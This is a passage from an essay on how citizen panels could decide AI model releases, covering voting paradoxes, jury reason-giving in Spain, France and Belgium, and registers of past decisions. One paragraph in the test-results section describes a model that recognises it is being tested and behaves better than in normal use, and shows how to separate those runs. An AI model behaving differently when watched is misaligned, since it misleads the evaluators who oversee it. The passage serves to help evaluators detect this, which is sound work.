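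The drawback is that the panel approves a system that 16 of its 25 members would refuse. Kornhauser and Sager discuss a similar criminal appeal. One of three judges thinks the police forced the confession, another thinks the jury selection was discriminatory, and the third sees no fault. If the judges vote issue by issue, the conviction stands, although two of the three think the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager find this result unfair, but they see a case for voting on issues because it helps a court develop clear approaches to forced confessions and to jury selection.

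Neither method always makes panels agree more often. Suppose 70% of citizens would accept each condition and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the other, so that 49% accept both. If members vote independently, two panels of 25 that vote on the outcome disagree about 50% of the time, while two that vote on the conditions disagree 7% of the time. But if 60% would accept each condition, so that 36% accept both, panels that vote on the outcome disagree 14% of the time and panels that vote on the conditions disagree 41% of the time. An organiser who runs a repeat-case audit can collect both kinds of vote and see which method produces more agreement on real dossiers.

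The two methods can also be manipulated in different ways. In a single vote between approval and refusal, a member who wants a refusal can do no better than vote for it, but voting on conditions gives some members a reason to lie. The eight who accept only (a) oppose the release, which will go ahead if everyone answers honestly. If five of them say that the safeguards are inadequate, (a) fails 12–13 and the panel refuses. The panel then records the safeguards as inadequate, although 17 members believed they were adequate, and later panels may rely on that finding.

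Outcome votes lose their advantage once members can also approve with conditions. Easterbrook cites a theorem that no voting system can rule out strategic voting when there are three or more options. For example, members who want unconditional approval might vote for conditional approval to prevent a refusal. An outcome vote also gives power to whoever writes up the reasons afterwards, because the vote does not settle which of the competing reasons was the panel's.

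### When earlier answers bind later ones

So far the panel has answered all its questions at once. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that take questions one at a time and treat their earlier answers as binding. If those answers imply an answer to a new question, the group must accept it even if most members disagree. Otherwise, the majority decides. List suggests that following precedent can be understood this way.

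Under this procedure, what happens to the 25-member panel's release depends on the order of the questions. In each order, the panel decides the first two questions by majority vote, and those answers determine the answer to the third.

| Question taken last | Answers by majority vote | Answer forced on the panel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve | safeguards adequate, benefits justify the risk | approve | approval |
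| Whether benefits justify the risk | safeguards adequate, do not approve | benefits do not justify the risk | refusal because of benefits |
| Whether safeguards are adequate | benefits justify the risk, do not approve | safeguards are inadequate | refusal because of safeguards |

A single panel can avoid this by voting on everything at once, but successive panels can't, because applications arrive one by one. Suppose several applications concern models of the same class with the same safeguards, and every panel divides as these 25 members do. If only the safeguards are in dispute in the first application and only the benefits in the second, both questions pass 17–8. A panel that then receives an application raising both questions must approve it, against the wishes of 16 members. If that application had come first, the panel would have refused it. Developers choose when to apply and what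 to ask for, so they would have good reason to get the easier questions settled first.

Members can also exploit the order of the votes. In List's example, a government has ruled out higher taxes and can afford to increase only two of three budgets. It has already promised more for education, and will vote on health before defence. A minister who favours both increases, but cares more about defence, votes against the health increase so that the government can still afford the defence one.

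Easterbrook makes the same argument about precedent in the Supreme Court. Suppose three justices believe in a broad constitutional right to privacy, three believe that it never covers sexual matters, and three would weigh privacy against other interests, protecting abortion but not sexual conduct. Six of the nine then think that abortion and sexual conduct must be treated alike. If the abortion case comes first, the court protects abortion and then, following precedent, sexual conduct. If the sexual conduct case comes first, the court protects neither. Easterbrook concludes that when there are three or more competing positions, a court should relax or abandon precedent and accept decisions that look contradictory.

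Kornhauser and Sager reply that a divided court can still be consistent. If three judges each follow a different rule about free speech, a repeat of an old case will get the same three votes and so the same result. This holds for a court whose judges stay for years, but it gives little reason to expect consistency from release panels, whose members change every time. Kornhauser and Sager also accept that decisions depend on the order of cases, and they call this dependence "endemic" to adjudication. A conscientious judge may decide an issue one way in case 51 and another way in case 451, because the decisions in between have changed which answer fits best with the rest of the law.

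Precedent makes later panels more consistent with earlier ones, but the answers they follow may depend on which developer applied first. A scheme can reduce this effect by letting later panels depart from earlier answers for good reason, though this makes decisions somewhat less consistent.

List proves that changing the order of the questions can reverse an answer only if the group's majority views, taken together, are inconsistent. Organisers can test for this by collecting secret answers to every question, including whether to approve, before they announce any result. For the panel of 25, the three counts would show the conflict. If the majority answers are consistent and settle every question, the order does not matter, and List shows that no single member can then get a preferred result by misreporting a view. The test depends on honest answers, and it covers only the current panel,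 whose views may still conflict with an earlier panel's findings.

### Drawing up the list

A fixed list of questions makes the answers of different panels comparable, but the designer has to word it carefully. List and Pettit point out that the questions a group treats as premises must be logically independent, so that any combination of answers makes sense. Condition (b) could easily fail this requirement, because the "remaining risk" depends on how well the safeguards work. A member who distrusts the safeguards might vote no on both conditions for that reason alone. The list could avoid this by asking whether the benefits would justify the risk if the safeguards worked as the dossier describes.

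The list should also be short, because a panel can accept every condition for a release that all its members oppose. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Two of the three accept each condition for the purchase, yet all three oppose it because each doubts a different condition. The same could happen on a panel of 25 voting on three conditions. If nine members doubt only the first, eight only the second and eight only the third, every condition passes with at least 16 votes, but all 25 members oppose the release.

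Panels that can attach conditions to an approval need a rule for split votes. Suppose nine members want to refuse, eight want to approve with identity checks, and eight want to approve with a filter on biology questions. Kornhauser and Sager describe two solutions for courts that face a similar three-way split. A court can reject the claim unless a majority agrees on a remedy, which here would mean refusing the release. Or it can vote first on whether the claimant should get anything, and then on what. Under that rule the panel would allow the release 16–9, and the nine who wanted to refuse it would help choose the condition. Either rule can be applied consistently, provided the scheme adopts it before the panel meets.

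#### Who writes it

Whoever writes the list of questions can change the result. The panel of 25 approves when it votes on two separate questions but refuses when it votes on one question that combines them. Wording can also change how people vote. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use List's model to explain why people answer differently when the same choice is presented differently. In their account, people consider background questions before the main one, and the presentation can change the sequence they follow.

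A separate group of citizens drawn by lot would be a better choice to set the questions than the panel or the secretariat. A panel that wrote its own list could adapt it to the release, but later panels would struggle to compare the answers, and members could choose questions to suit the result they wanted. The secretariat would write a more uniform list, but would gain influence over every decision. The separate group would adopt a list for several years at a time, perhaps from a draft by the secretariat, and should do so when no application is pending. Schauer, writing about courts, questions the common belief that concrete disputes are the best setting for making general rules, since a particular case may distort judgement more than it helps. An argument over one famous model could distort a list of questions in the same way. But a list written entirely in the abstract may miss something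 important, so the group could test its draft on a few old dossiers.

#### How large a majority to require

A higher threshold can prevent contradictions. List and Pettit report that for three questions (the two conditions and whether both hold), it is enough to require more than two-thirds of members to support an answer. If all three answers pass, fewer than a third of members disagree with each one, so at least one member agrees with all three. Because that member's answers are consistent, the panel's are too.

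But this does not help the 16 opponents. On a panel of 25, more than two-thirds means at least 17 votes. Each condition gets exactly 17, while the vote against approval gets 16, one too few. The panel has therefore accepted both conditions and must approve the release. To guarantee that a panel voting on two conditions never approves a release that most members oppose, the threshold must be above three-quarters, or at least 19 of 25 votes. With three conditions, it must be above five-sixths, or at least 21 of 25.

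Such thresholds will leave many questions without an answer, so the scheme also needs a default. Kornhauser and Sager observe that a court's voting threshold and default result determine which kind of mistake it makes more often. Refusal is a sensible default for publishing weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But if 18 of 25 members think the safeguards adequate and the rules require 19, the register should record that the panel did not reach the threshold, not that the safeguards were inadequate, because only seven members thought so.

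#### What to do when the answers conflict

Conflicts will still occur under simple majorities, just as Spanish juries, which answer written lists of questions, sometimes contradict themselves. The panel should first discuss the conflict and vote again. According to List and Pettit, discussion can help if it makes it possible to line members up so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other. The majority answers then match those of the middle member and cannot conflict. The eight members who accept only (b) prevent such an order here. If they came to doubt the benefits as well, (b) would fail 9–16 and the panel would have a clear reason to refuse. But discussion may not produce such an order, and organisers should not press members to change their minds just to make the record consistent.

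If the conflict survives a second vote, the scheme could give someone the authority to resolve it, which is another of List and Pettit's solutions. That person would probably be a chair or a member of the secretariat, who would then decide the hardest cases. A rule fixed in advance is safer. For published weights, the scheme could require a majority for each condition and for approval, so the panel of 25 would refuse. For a model that its developer can withdraw, the scheme could let the votes on the conditions decide, since developers would then know which tests they had to pass. In both cases the register should show all the votes and mark the conflict, so that a later panel does not mistake a 17–8 vote on safeguards for the reason behind a refusal.

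## Getting written reasons from a panel of citizens

If a panel votes 17–8 that a model's safeguards are adequate, a later panel cannot tell why from the vote alone. The members may have trusted the test results, or thought that the developer could switch the model off if anything went wrong. The difference matters if the next developer has equally good test results but plans to publish the weights, and so could not switch the model off. With written reasons, the later panel can see which facts the earlier one relied on and check whether they still hold. A developer whose release the panel refused can see what to fix, and a reviewer can notice if the panel misread a table.

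Having to give reasons may also improve the discussion. *A Different Story Line for 12 Angry Men* (Jimeno-Bulnes, 2007) suggests that it can partly replace a unanimity rule, because jurors who already have a majority must still talk about the evidence. *La motivation en actes* (Perrocheau, Zerouki-Cottin and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with French judges who preside over trials with jurors. These judges get jurors to argue more rigorously by announcing at the start that the court will have to explain its verdict. Neither work measured the effect, and nobody appears to have tested whether separate groups agree more often when they must give reasons. A repeat-case audit could test this by asking half of the panels for reasons and the other half only for votes.

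### How Spain's jury explains itself

Juries that decide without judges rarely explain their verdicts. Spanish juries have had to explain theirs since the country brought back jury trials in the 1990s. The rules are in a 1995 law, available in English as the Ministerio de Justicia's *Organic Act 5/1995, dated May 22, on Jury Court* (2017).

The presiding judge gives nine citizens a numbered list of alleged facts, and they vote on whether each is proven. A fact that counts against the accused needs seven votes, and a fact in the accused's favour needs five. The jurors then vote on guilt, with the same thresholds. Their written record lists the facts they found proven, the facts they found unproven and the verdict, followed by a "succinct explanation" of why they accepted or rejected the facts. It ends with any incidents during the deliberation. If answers are missing or contradict each other,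 the judge must send the record back. After three failed returns, a new jury hears the case, and if that jury also fails, the judge acquits.

Judges found it hard to write the lists that jurors vote on. *Legal Interpreter for the Jury* (Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans, 2016) reports that early lists ranged from a handful of questions to nearly a hundred. It illustrates the risk of contradiction with a case from Burgos about an unlicensed gun. One statement on the list was that the shots came from a semi-automatic pistol and that the accused did not have the required licence. This counted against the accused, so it needed seven votes. Another statement, that the accused was not guilty of possessing a pistol without a licence, needed only five. A jury could accept both, and a court could then reject the verdict as contradictory.

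Unlike in the discursive dilemma, this could happen only if some jurors gave conflicting answers. Seven votes plus five make 12, but there are only nine jurors, so at least three would have to support both statements. They might see no conflict, because the first statement does not state that the accused had the pistol, and the second is a judgement about guilt rather than a fact. Clearer wording would prevent most such mistakes.

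Judges can also tell the jury which questions to skip. In another example from Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans, one statement is that the accused took the victim by surprise and cut his neck, and another is that the accused killed him recklessly, without meaning to. An experienced judge tells jurors to vote on the second only if they have rejected the first. The list for a release panel could likewise have members skip the question of whether an extra filter on biology questions would be enough, unless they had found the existing safeguards inadequate.

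### Verdicts overturned for poor reasons

In Spain's best-known jury trial, in 1997, the jury acquitted Mikel Otegi, a young Basque nationalist, of murdering two Basque police officers, on the ground that a temporary mental disorder excused the killings. Critics suspected that the jurors feared reprisals from the armed group ETA. The jurors' explanation was too general to settle whether the critics were right. Jimeno-Bulnes recounts that the jurors' form listed 91 facts, and that they explained none of them individually, referring only in general terms to the evidence as a whole.

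The high court of the Basque Country found the reasons inadequate and ordered a new trial, and Spain's Supreme Court and Constitutional Court upheld the order. Otegi had fled by then. After his arrest in France, he was tried again in 2012 in a court for terrorism cases, where professional judges instead of a jury convicted him and sentenced him to 34 years in prison. Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans also report that the share of Spaniards who would rather face a jury than a judge fell from 49% in 1996 to 32% after the first trial, though the acquittal may have angered people more than the missing reasons did.

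In another case, requiring reasons helped to undo a wrongful conviction. In 2001 a jury in Málaga voted seven to two, the narrowest margin the law allows, to convict Dolores Vázquez of murdering 19-year-old Rocío Wanninkhof. The regional high court overturned the conviction because the jury had not given adequate reasons. After DNA evidence had helped to convict another man of a different murder, a jury found unanimously in 2006 that he had killed Wanninkhof too. Vázquez had spent 17 months in custody. The first jury's explanation had not revealed the mistake to the judges, so the case only partly supports the idea that reviewers can spot errors by reading reasons. Thaman (2011), in *Should Criminal Juries Give Reasons for Their Verdicts?*, nevertheless proposes the Spanish rules as a way to reduce wrongful convictions in the United States.

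Poor reasoning seems to have been common. Jimeno-Bulnes cites an estimate that more than half of all verdicts had inadequate reasons, although it comes from a critic who wanted judges and citizens to decide together. The figure also depends on what counts as adequate, and the Supreme Court has used three standards. Under the strictest, jurors must describe their whole deliberation, while under the loosest they need only refer generally to the evidence. The court seems to prefer a middle standard, under which jurors list the evidence that mattered on each point but need not reason like judges. A release panel could meet this standard on technical questions by citing pages of the dossier. On value judgements, members would also have to say which benefit and which risk they compared and why one outweighed the other, because no page can establish that a benefit is worth a risk.

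Spain's Constitutional Court also accepts less detailed reasons for an acquittal than for a conviction. A scheme for AI releases could similarly require the most detailed reasons when a panel allows a developer to publish a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed.

### The clerk in the deliberation room

Because jurors struggled with the writing, court clerks came to play a larger part. Each Spanish court has a clerk with a law degree who manages its procedures. Only the clerk may enter the room while the jury deliberates, and only if the jury's spokesperson asks for help and the judge agrees. The law limits this help "strictly" to writing the record, but it is hard to help jurors write their reasons without influencing those reasons.

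Thaman studied the first year of trials, and Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans retell several episodes from it. In one murder trial, jurors asked the clerk whether they could delete the words "intent to kill" from an answer. The clerk explained that the accused would then not be guilty of murder. The jurors left the words in and convicted the accused. In another trial, the jury called for the clerk four times, and the clerk spent 45 minutes helping to draft the verdict.

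Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans later interviewed a small number of clerks, found through personal contacts, recommendations and an email list. The clerks' experience ranged from six or seven jury trials to nearly eighty. One wanted Spain to abolish the jury, while another praised what jurors learn from serving. All of them had helped juries write, but they described the job differently.

One clerk answered only "very slight and small questions", mostly about legal language, and thought a clerk should only translate legal terms and warn against contradictions. Another said that jurors usually knew their reasons but could not write them down coherently, and helped them to do so. The most experienced clerk went further, reading each draft before the judge saw it and telling jurors when two answers contradicted each other, but insisted on remaining "outside" the decision. This clerk also told jurors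 to explain every answer in "7, 8, or 10 lines minimum" and to say what the witnesses, the experts and the scientific evidence had each contributed.

So few interviews cannot show how common each approach is, and Jimeno-Bulnes and Hans have not examined whether the choice of approach affects verdicts, though it easily could. In the gun case, a clerk who pointed out the contradiction would leave the jury to choose which statement to drop, the one that led to conviction or the one that led to acquittal. A hint about which looked weaker could decide the case, and nobody outside the room would know. By contrast, jurors who want more instructions from the judge receive them at a public hearing with the lawyers present. A release panel should have help with writing, but someone should record that help so that others can check it.

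### What Europe's human rights court required

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) concerned Richard Taxquet, who was convicted with others of murdering a Belgian politician. After a trial of more than two months, the jury answered 32 questions. Only four were about Taxquet: whether he was guilty of the murder and of an attempted murder, and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. The questions were worded the same way for all eight defendants and mentioned no specific evidence, so Taxquet could not tell what the jury thought he had done.

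The court held that the trial was unfair, but it did not require juries to give reasons. It required that the accused and the public be able to understand the verdict, as a protection against arbitrary decisions. Written reasons can achieve this, as can guidance from the judge and precise questions for the jury to answer. The court also considers whether the accused can appeal. In an earlier French case, it had accepted a verdict without reasons because the jury had answered 768 questions.

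The test from human rights law on criminal trials is useful here, although that law would not directly govern a panel that decides on a product. If a developer can work out from the questions and votes why the panel refused, long reasons add little. When the panel votes on just two or three broad questions, the developer will rarely be able to work this out from the votes.

Belgium had already changed its law by then, because a smaller chamber of the same court had ruled in 2009 that juries should explain each answer. Under the reform, which took effect in January 2010, twelve jurors still reached the verdict alone. The judges then joined them to write down the main reasons, without having to answer every argument.

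France followed in 2012, when it began requiring written reasons for verdicts reached with jurors. Its judges and jurors already deliberated together, and the new law required the presiding judge or another judge on the case to write the reasons. When the court convicts, the reasons must state the main evidence that persuaded it. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2017-694 QPC du 2 mars 2018* (2018) also quotes a rule that this evidence must have come up in the deliberation before the votes.

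Perrocheau and colleagues examined 317 French decisions from the first two years. In 54% of the texts, the judge listed the evidence against the accused in as much detail as possible. In about 11% the judge wrote very little, sometimes only a few lines, and in 4.5% the judge mostly made unsupported assertions. Complex cases had longer texts, but length also depended heavily on which judge presided. Defence lawyers and prosecutors often did not read the reasons, even when they were deciding whether to appeal. Developers would probably be more interested in reading a panel's reasons, since they could use them to prepare their next application.

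After these reforms, some governments abolished juries or used them less. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* notes that the Swiss canton of Geneva required reasons from juries in 1992, with limited success, and later abolished its jury. In 2016 Belgium moved most serious cases to professional judges. According to Affergan, Besnier and Jolivet (2016), in *La construction de la motivation des décisions criminelles à l'audience*, the main motive was to save time, because a trial that took ten days with a jury could take one day without it. Requiring reasons lengthens a process that governments may already find slow, so designers should plan for the extra time from the start.

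### Whether the reasons are the real ones

Some Spanish scholars object that a jury decides spontaneously, and that formal reasons written afterwards misrepresent how it decided. A related worry is that the reasons are those of whoever drafts them rather than the jury's, as people also suspect of the staff who help write trade rulings. Affergan and colleagues ask whether the reasons given by a court that includes citizens do more than put its decision into legal language. In a separate opinion in Taxquet, Judge Jebens doubted that the Belgian method of writing reasons could reflect the jurors' views, because the judges who help write them take no part in reaching the verdict.

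France avoids that problem because its judges take part throughout, but a commentary by the Conseil constitutionnel records the argument that requiring reasons would give professional judges too much power over jurors. Perrocheau and colleagues found that some presiding judges prepare a draft during the hearing, before the jurors have deliberated. Others write afterwards and show the text to the jurors, who sometimes amend it. All the judges said that the text must reflect the deliberation, but a juror who sees a finished draft from an experienced judge may hesitate to object.

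*Twelve Angrier Men* (Curci, 2019) proposes that jurors reach a verdict alone and only then ask a legally trained officer to help them express their reasons. This prevents the officer from influencing the verdict, but not the reasons. The French rule about evidence raised before the votes protects the reasons instead, since a drafter who follows it cannot add new grounds afterwards. A scheme can adopt both rules.

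Written reasons can be useful to later panels even if they do not reflect the members' actual motives. A later panel needs an argument that it can test and apply, and others can hold the original panel to the argument it published. But such reasons do not help the applicant. Suppose a panel refuses a model because its members distrust the company, but cites weak safeguards in its written reasons. The company will spend a year on better safeguards and may be refused again.

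Organisers can check for this in two ways. They can ask members to note their reasons privately before drafting starts, then compare the notes with the published text. Members may be unaware of their motives or hide them, so a second check should not depend on what they report. If panels say they refused because of weak safeguards, organisers can give other panels the same dossier with stronger safeguards. If those panels refuse just as often, weak safeguards were probably not the real reason for the refusals.

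### A drafting procedure

No panel has tried this whole procedure, but most of its parts come from the courts described above. On the first day, the facilitators tell members that they will have to give reasons. During the discussion, the members list the arguments for and against each answer in their own words, citing a page of the dossier for every factual claim. They close the list before voting so that nobody can add a convenient argument later.

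Members then vote in secret. On the same ballot, they each mark up to three arguments that mattered most for each answer, with space to add any that nobody raised aloud. If more than half of the members who gave the winning answer marked an argument, the text can present it as the panel's reason. The text attributes less common arguments to "some members" and gives the number. If no argument meets that threshold, the text should record this so that later panels know the answer has no agreed basis.

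#### Who drafts, and who helps

In Spain, the jury's spokesperson writes the record unless they disagree with the majority, in which case the jurors choose someone else. A release panel could ask for volunteers among the members who supported the decision and pick three by lot to write the reasons. A staff member who did not prepare the dossier can type, explain the rules and point out a missing answer or a contradiction, but may not suggest an argument or say which of two conflicting answers to drop. An audio recording of the drafting session would let auditors check that the staff member kept to these limits.

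The scheme can give panels a form with fixed headings. France's Ministry of Justice sent courts both model forms and suggested wording. Suggesting wording to panels would be a mistake, because stock sentences would make different panels' reasons look more alike than they are.

#### Voting on the text

The panel votes on the text the next day, one paragraph at a time. All members say whether the paragraph describes the evidence accurately, and those who gave the winning answer also say whether it states their reasons. If a paragraph fails, the drafters revise it once. If it fails again, the organisers publish the list of arguments with the number of marks for each, and the decision stands. A panel should not lose its decision because its reasons were badly written, as happened in the Otegi case.

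An outside reviewer should read the text before the members go home, because nobody can send questions back to a panel that has disbanded. The reviewer checks that every answer has a reason and that the cited pages support the factual claims, but does not judge whether the reasons are convincing, because a reviewer who disliked a decision could then keep rejecting its reasons. If the panel has misread a fact that mattered, or its answers conflict, the members hear the correction and vote again on the affected questions.

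#### Minority reasons and length

The Spanish form has no section for the views of outvoted jurors. A release panel's form should have one, because a warning that failed to persuade the panel may later come true. Outvoted members would write their own paragraph, under the same word limit as the majority. The text would give the number of members on each side but no names, so that companies and campaigners cannot single anyone out.

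A limit of 150 words per question for each side would keep the whole text to about two pages. Affergan and colleagues found that short French and Belgian reasons reached defendants, complainants and journalists, while Swiss ones, which can run to about fifty pages, reached only judges and lawyers. Within the limit, the majority should state its answer, the facts it relied on, the best opposing argument, why that argument failed, and what would have changed its answer.

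#### A specimen

The model, the evidence and the panel of 25 in this example are invented.

> We approved Heron 2 by 16 votes to 9, with one condition. We voted 18–7 that the safeguards are adequate. Outside testers made 600 attempts to get help with breaking into computer systems, and four succeeded (page 31). Fifteen of the 18 relied mainly on this result. Ten also gave weight to the developer's ability to withdraw the model. The best opposing argument was that the test lasted only three weeks and criminals will have longer. We agree, so our condition is that the developer must pay for a new outside test every three months and withdraw the model if more than 2% of attempts succeed. We would have found the safeguards inadequate if the developer had planned to publish the weights. We also voted 20–5 that the benefits justify the risk if the safeguards work as described. Small hospitals cannot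 afford specialists to find flaws in their software, and in a trial the model found most of the flaws (pages 44–47). Fourteen of the 20 gave this reason. Some members feared that large companies would gain most, but we thought the help to hospitals was still worth having. We would have voted no on this question if hospitals could already get similar help from a safer product. In the minority, seven of us thought a three-week test was too short to rely on, and five thought the benefits were too small because the hospital trial covered only six sites. Three of us held both views.

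A developer planning a similar model could see from this text that a longer test would answer the most common objection. A later panel asked to approve a version with published weights could see that the Heron 2 approval does not support approving that version. Ten members had relied on the developer's ability to withdraw the model, and the panel had said that publishing the weights would change its answer.

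## Keeping a register in which like releases can be found

The written reasons for the Heron 2 decision help a later panel only if its members know about them and can tell whether their own case resembles Heron 2. Once a scheme has made a few dozen decisions, nobody will read them all, so panels need a register they can search. Research ethics boards have tried to build such registers and found it hard to summarise decisions well. With AI releases, it is also hard to say which cases are alike, because the models, the tests and the available alternatives can all change within months.

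### How ethics boards manage without a register

American research ethics boards, called institutional review boards, do much the same job as the English committees that split over identical applications. Laura Stark gave 18 of them a hypothetical study of whether employers screen ex-convicts by race, and according to Inside Higher Ed, the boards responded very differently from one another. She also recorded the meetings of three boards for a year. In *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011), she concludes that the problems members notice depend somewhat on the individual, and that members then reason by analogy with cases they already know.

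The National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies* recounts that other researchers blamed inconsistency on uneven staffing, time and training. Stark added a second cause: board members rarely applied broad rules to a study and instead compared it with past cases, which differ from board to board. Stark calls these past cases "local precedents". Because boards rely on memory, Stark expects those with stable membership to get stuck in their habits and those with high turnover to decide similar cases differently over time.

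Each release panel would have entirely new members with no past cases in common, so one panel might compare a new model with a recent scandal or a film, and the next might compare it with something else. A register would give every panel the same cases to compare with.

### What happened when boards kept records

Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a hospital in Toronto, built a "decision bank" for its ethics board. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* (Bean, Henry and colleagues, 2010) describes how the bank files decisions under issues such as consent, study design and privacy. This would suit release panels too, since a panel considering identity checks could see how others had handled them for quite different models. But a ruling on identity checks makes little sense without the facts of its case, so each issue should link to the full entry. Bean and colleagues hoped the bank would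 make decisions quicker, more consistent and more accountable. It was still new when they wrote, and they described how the hospital built it but did not report its effect on decisions.

Only Sunnybrook's own people can use its bank, while the University of Otago in New Zealand keeps a public archive. In England and Wales, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers requests to use medical records without consent, compiles summaries of decided cases. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that ethics boards do the same, so that a change of members affects the outcome less.

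Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, ran a pilot to find out how to write such summaries. They worked with AEREO, a consortium that studies ethics review. One of the team, Holly Fernandez Lynch, told Relias Media that they took past decisions on research comparing the effectiveness of treatments and tried several methods of summarising them. They judged each method on four criteria:

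- comprehensiveness, or whether the summary covers what mattered
- validity, or whether it represents the decision accurately
- searchability
- efficiency, or how little work it takes to produce

None of the methods met all four, and the work was harder than the team expected. The criteria partly conflict, because a fuller summary takes longer to write. Old records are also hard to summarise well. Rosenfeld points out in *Managing What You Can't Measure* (2020) that American rules require minutes to give reasons only for disputed decisions, and that boards often write the minimum, presumably for fear of lawsuits. The team concluded that boards should write summaries while they review a study rather than reconstruct them afterwards. Five years later, AEREO's *Current Projects* (2026) still lists the precedent bank as work in progress, along with research into what helps or hinders institutions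 in using one.

Release panels can find time to write register entries more easily than ethics committees can. An extra half-hour of writing for each application would add about three hours to an English ethics committee's meeting. A release panel could spend a morning on each entry and would already have its written reasons to work from.

These projects show that an institution can build a register, but nobody appears to have measured whether it makes decisions more consistent. Murphy, in *Ethics Outside the Box*, predicts that it would, because published cases would clarify vague terms such as "minimal risk". That is plausible, but the pilot's four criteria concerned the summaries, not the decisions that boards would make after reading them. A repeat-case audit could test this by giving the register to half of the panels that hear the same dossier. The organisers would first have to remove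 any entry about that release, or the panels might copy the earlier decision.

### What an entry should hold

An entry should be short enough for a panel to read and detailed enough for it to check. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* puts Anthropic's system card for that model, the document describing its abilities and risks, at 244 pages. Nobody could compare ten of those. Rosenfeld describes how early electronic medical records gave doctors every document about a patient and left them with too much to read. A release register could avoid this with a summary of one or two pages that links to the full documents. It would contain:

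- the request, including the exact version of the model, its safeguards and who would get access
- each test, with its date, who ran it, the number of attempts and the number of successes
- the factors for and against approval, with pages of the dossier
- the decision and any conditions, with deadlines and the name of whoever checks them
- the votes on every question, including any threshold that the panel missed
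- the reasons of the majority and the minority
- later events, such as accidents, broken safeguards, unmet conditions and later panels' use of the entry

Each entry should cover a release rather than a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together and, according to Axios, offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. A panel could reasonably approve one and refuse the other, and a single entry for both would obscure the reason.

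The register also needs a fixed copy of whatever the panel read. Two days after the launch, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had a list of corrections. Anthropic had put the wrong model name on figures in three sections, and noted that an earlier text described the initial version of one set of safeguards. These corrections may not have changed a decision, but a later panel that opened the current card would not see exactly what the earlier panel saw. Staff should therefore add dated notes to an entry and never overwrite it.

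The register should label later events carefully, because a harmful outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness* (Lynch, 2024) lists three possible explanations when something goes wrong after an ethics board approves a study: the cause was outside the board's control, the decision was unreasonable, or people disagree about what is reasonable. If criminals misuse an approved model by a method that no tester could have foreseen, the entry should report the harm and the new method without marking the approval as a mistake. A panel considering a similar model can then ask about that method.

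### What makes two releases alike

Lynch contrasts rules with standards, such as the requirement that a study's risks be "reasonable", which take judgement to apply and have several acceptable answers. A speed limit is a rule and needs no precedents, because anyone can check a driver's speed against it. Panels apply a standard when they decide whether a model's benefits justify its risk. Past cases can partly clarify what the standard means, but two panels may reach opposite and equally defensible decisions in similar cases, so a search of the register should return both.

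A small difference between cases can also change the decision. Andrew Hedrick, who works with Ohio State University's ethics boards, gave Relias Media the example of an online survey of hospital patients. A board might treat the answers as anonymous if they include only age, gender, ethnicity and number of children, but adding a postcode could identify many of the respondents. Somebody has to know which details could change a decision about an AI model. The obvious candidates are test results, safeguards, access, changes between versions and the alternatives already available.

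#### Test results

Percentages can exaggerate differences, and a panel can see this only if the register entry gives the counts. In the Heron 2 test, four of 600 attempts succeeded, or 0.7%. If nine of 600 attempts succeeded against a later model, its rate of 1.5% would look more than twice as bad. But the difference is only five attempts, with a standard error of about 3.6 (the square root of 4 + 9), so chance could easily explain it.

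Testers also can't use a test to tell models apart once most of them score near the maximum. Two models that each solve 98 of 100 hacking tasks may differ greatly on harder tasks. Testers then move to a harder test, on which a score of 60% may reflect more ability than 98% did on the old one. To compare scores across the two tests, they can run several models on both, including at least one that a panel has already judged. Developers should therefore have to keep judged versions available to testers, even after they stop selling them.

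A panel comparing two scores also needs to know whether the testers used the same effort setting, tools and budget. One of Anthropic's corrections concerned Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. The card had first reported that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort, but it did best at "high".

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in normal use. Suppose models A and B each misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 test runs. Model A showed signs of recognising the test in 800 runs and behaved well in all of them, so it misbehaved in 10 of the other 200, or 5%. Model B never showed such signs, so its rate is 1%. An entry should give separate results for runs with and without signs of recognition. A model might recognise a test without showing any sign of it, so reports from actual use, added to the entry later, are a useful check.

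#### Safeguards and access

How much a safeguard protects depends on who uses the model. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not design Mythos 5 to be safe for general use. Weak filters matter much more when anybody can sign up than when the company picks the users. Filters that run on the company's own computers protect nobody once the company has published the weights. Panels should therefore compare safeguards and access together.

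Safeguards also change after approval. Anthropic judged Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release, but said it had made them stricter than ideal, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. It planned to reduce these false alarms after launch. Better filters could do this safely, but simply loosening the filters would also let more dangerous requests through. If a later developer tells a panel that its safeguards match Fable 5's, the panel should ask which month's version the developer means and whether anyone has tested that version.

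#### Small steps between versions

Companies update AI models so often that a panel cannot judge every version. European banking law addresses a similar problem with the models banks use to estimate lending risk. According to iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026), where "IRB" refers to banks' internal ratings, a bank needs approval before making a material change to such a model, but only has to notify the authorities of a smaller one. An AI scheme could similarly send only material changes to a panel.

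A rule that requires a new review only for large changes would have to compare each version with the last one a panel judged. Otherwise a developer could make a large change in small steps. If the threshold is a 15% gain in some measure of ability, and each version is compared only with the one before it, five successive gains of 10% would all pass without review. The fifth version would then score 61% higher on that measure than the one the panel approved (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

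A release's name doesn't show how much has changed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different names but share a model. "Kimi K3.1" sounds like a slight revision of Kimi K3, but Moonshot left cyberattack material out of K3.1's training.

#### Risk compared with what is already available

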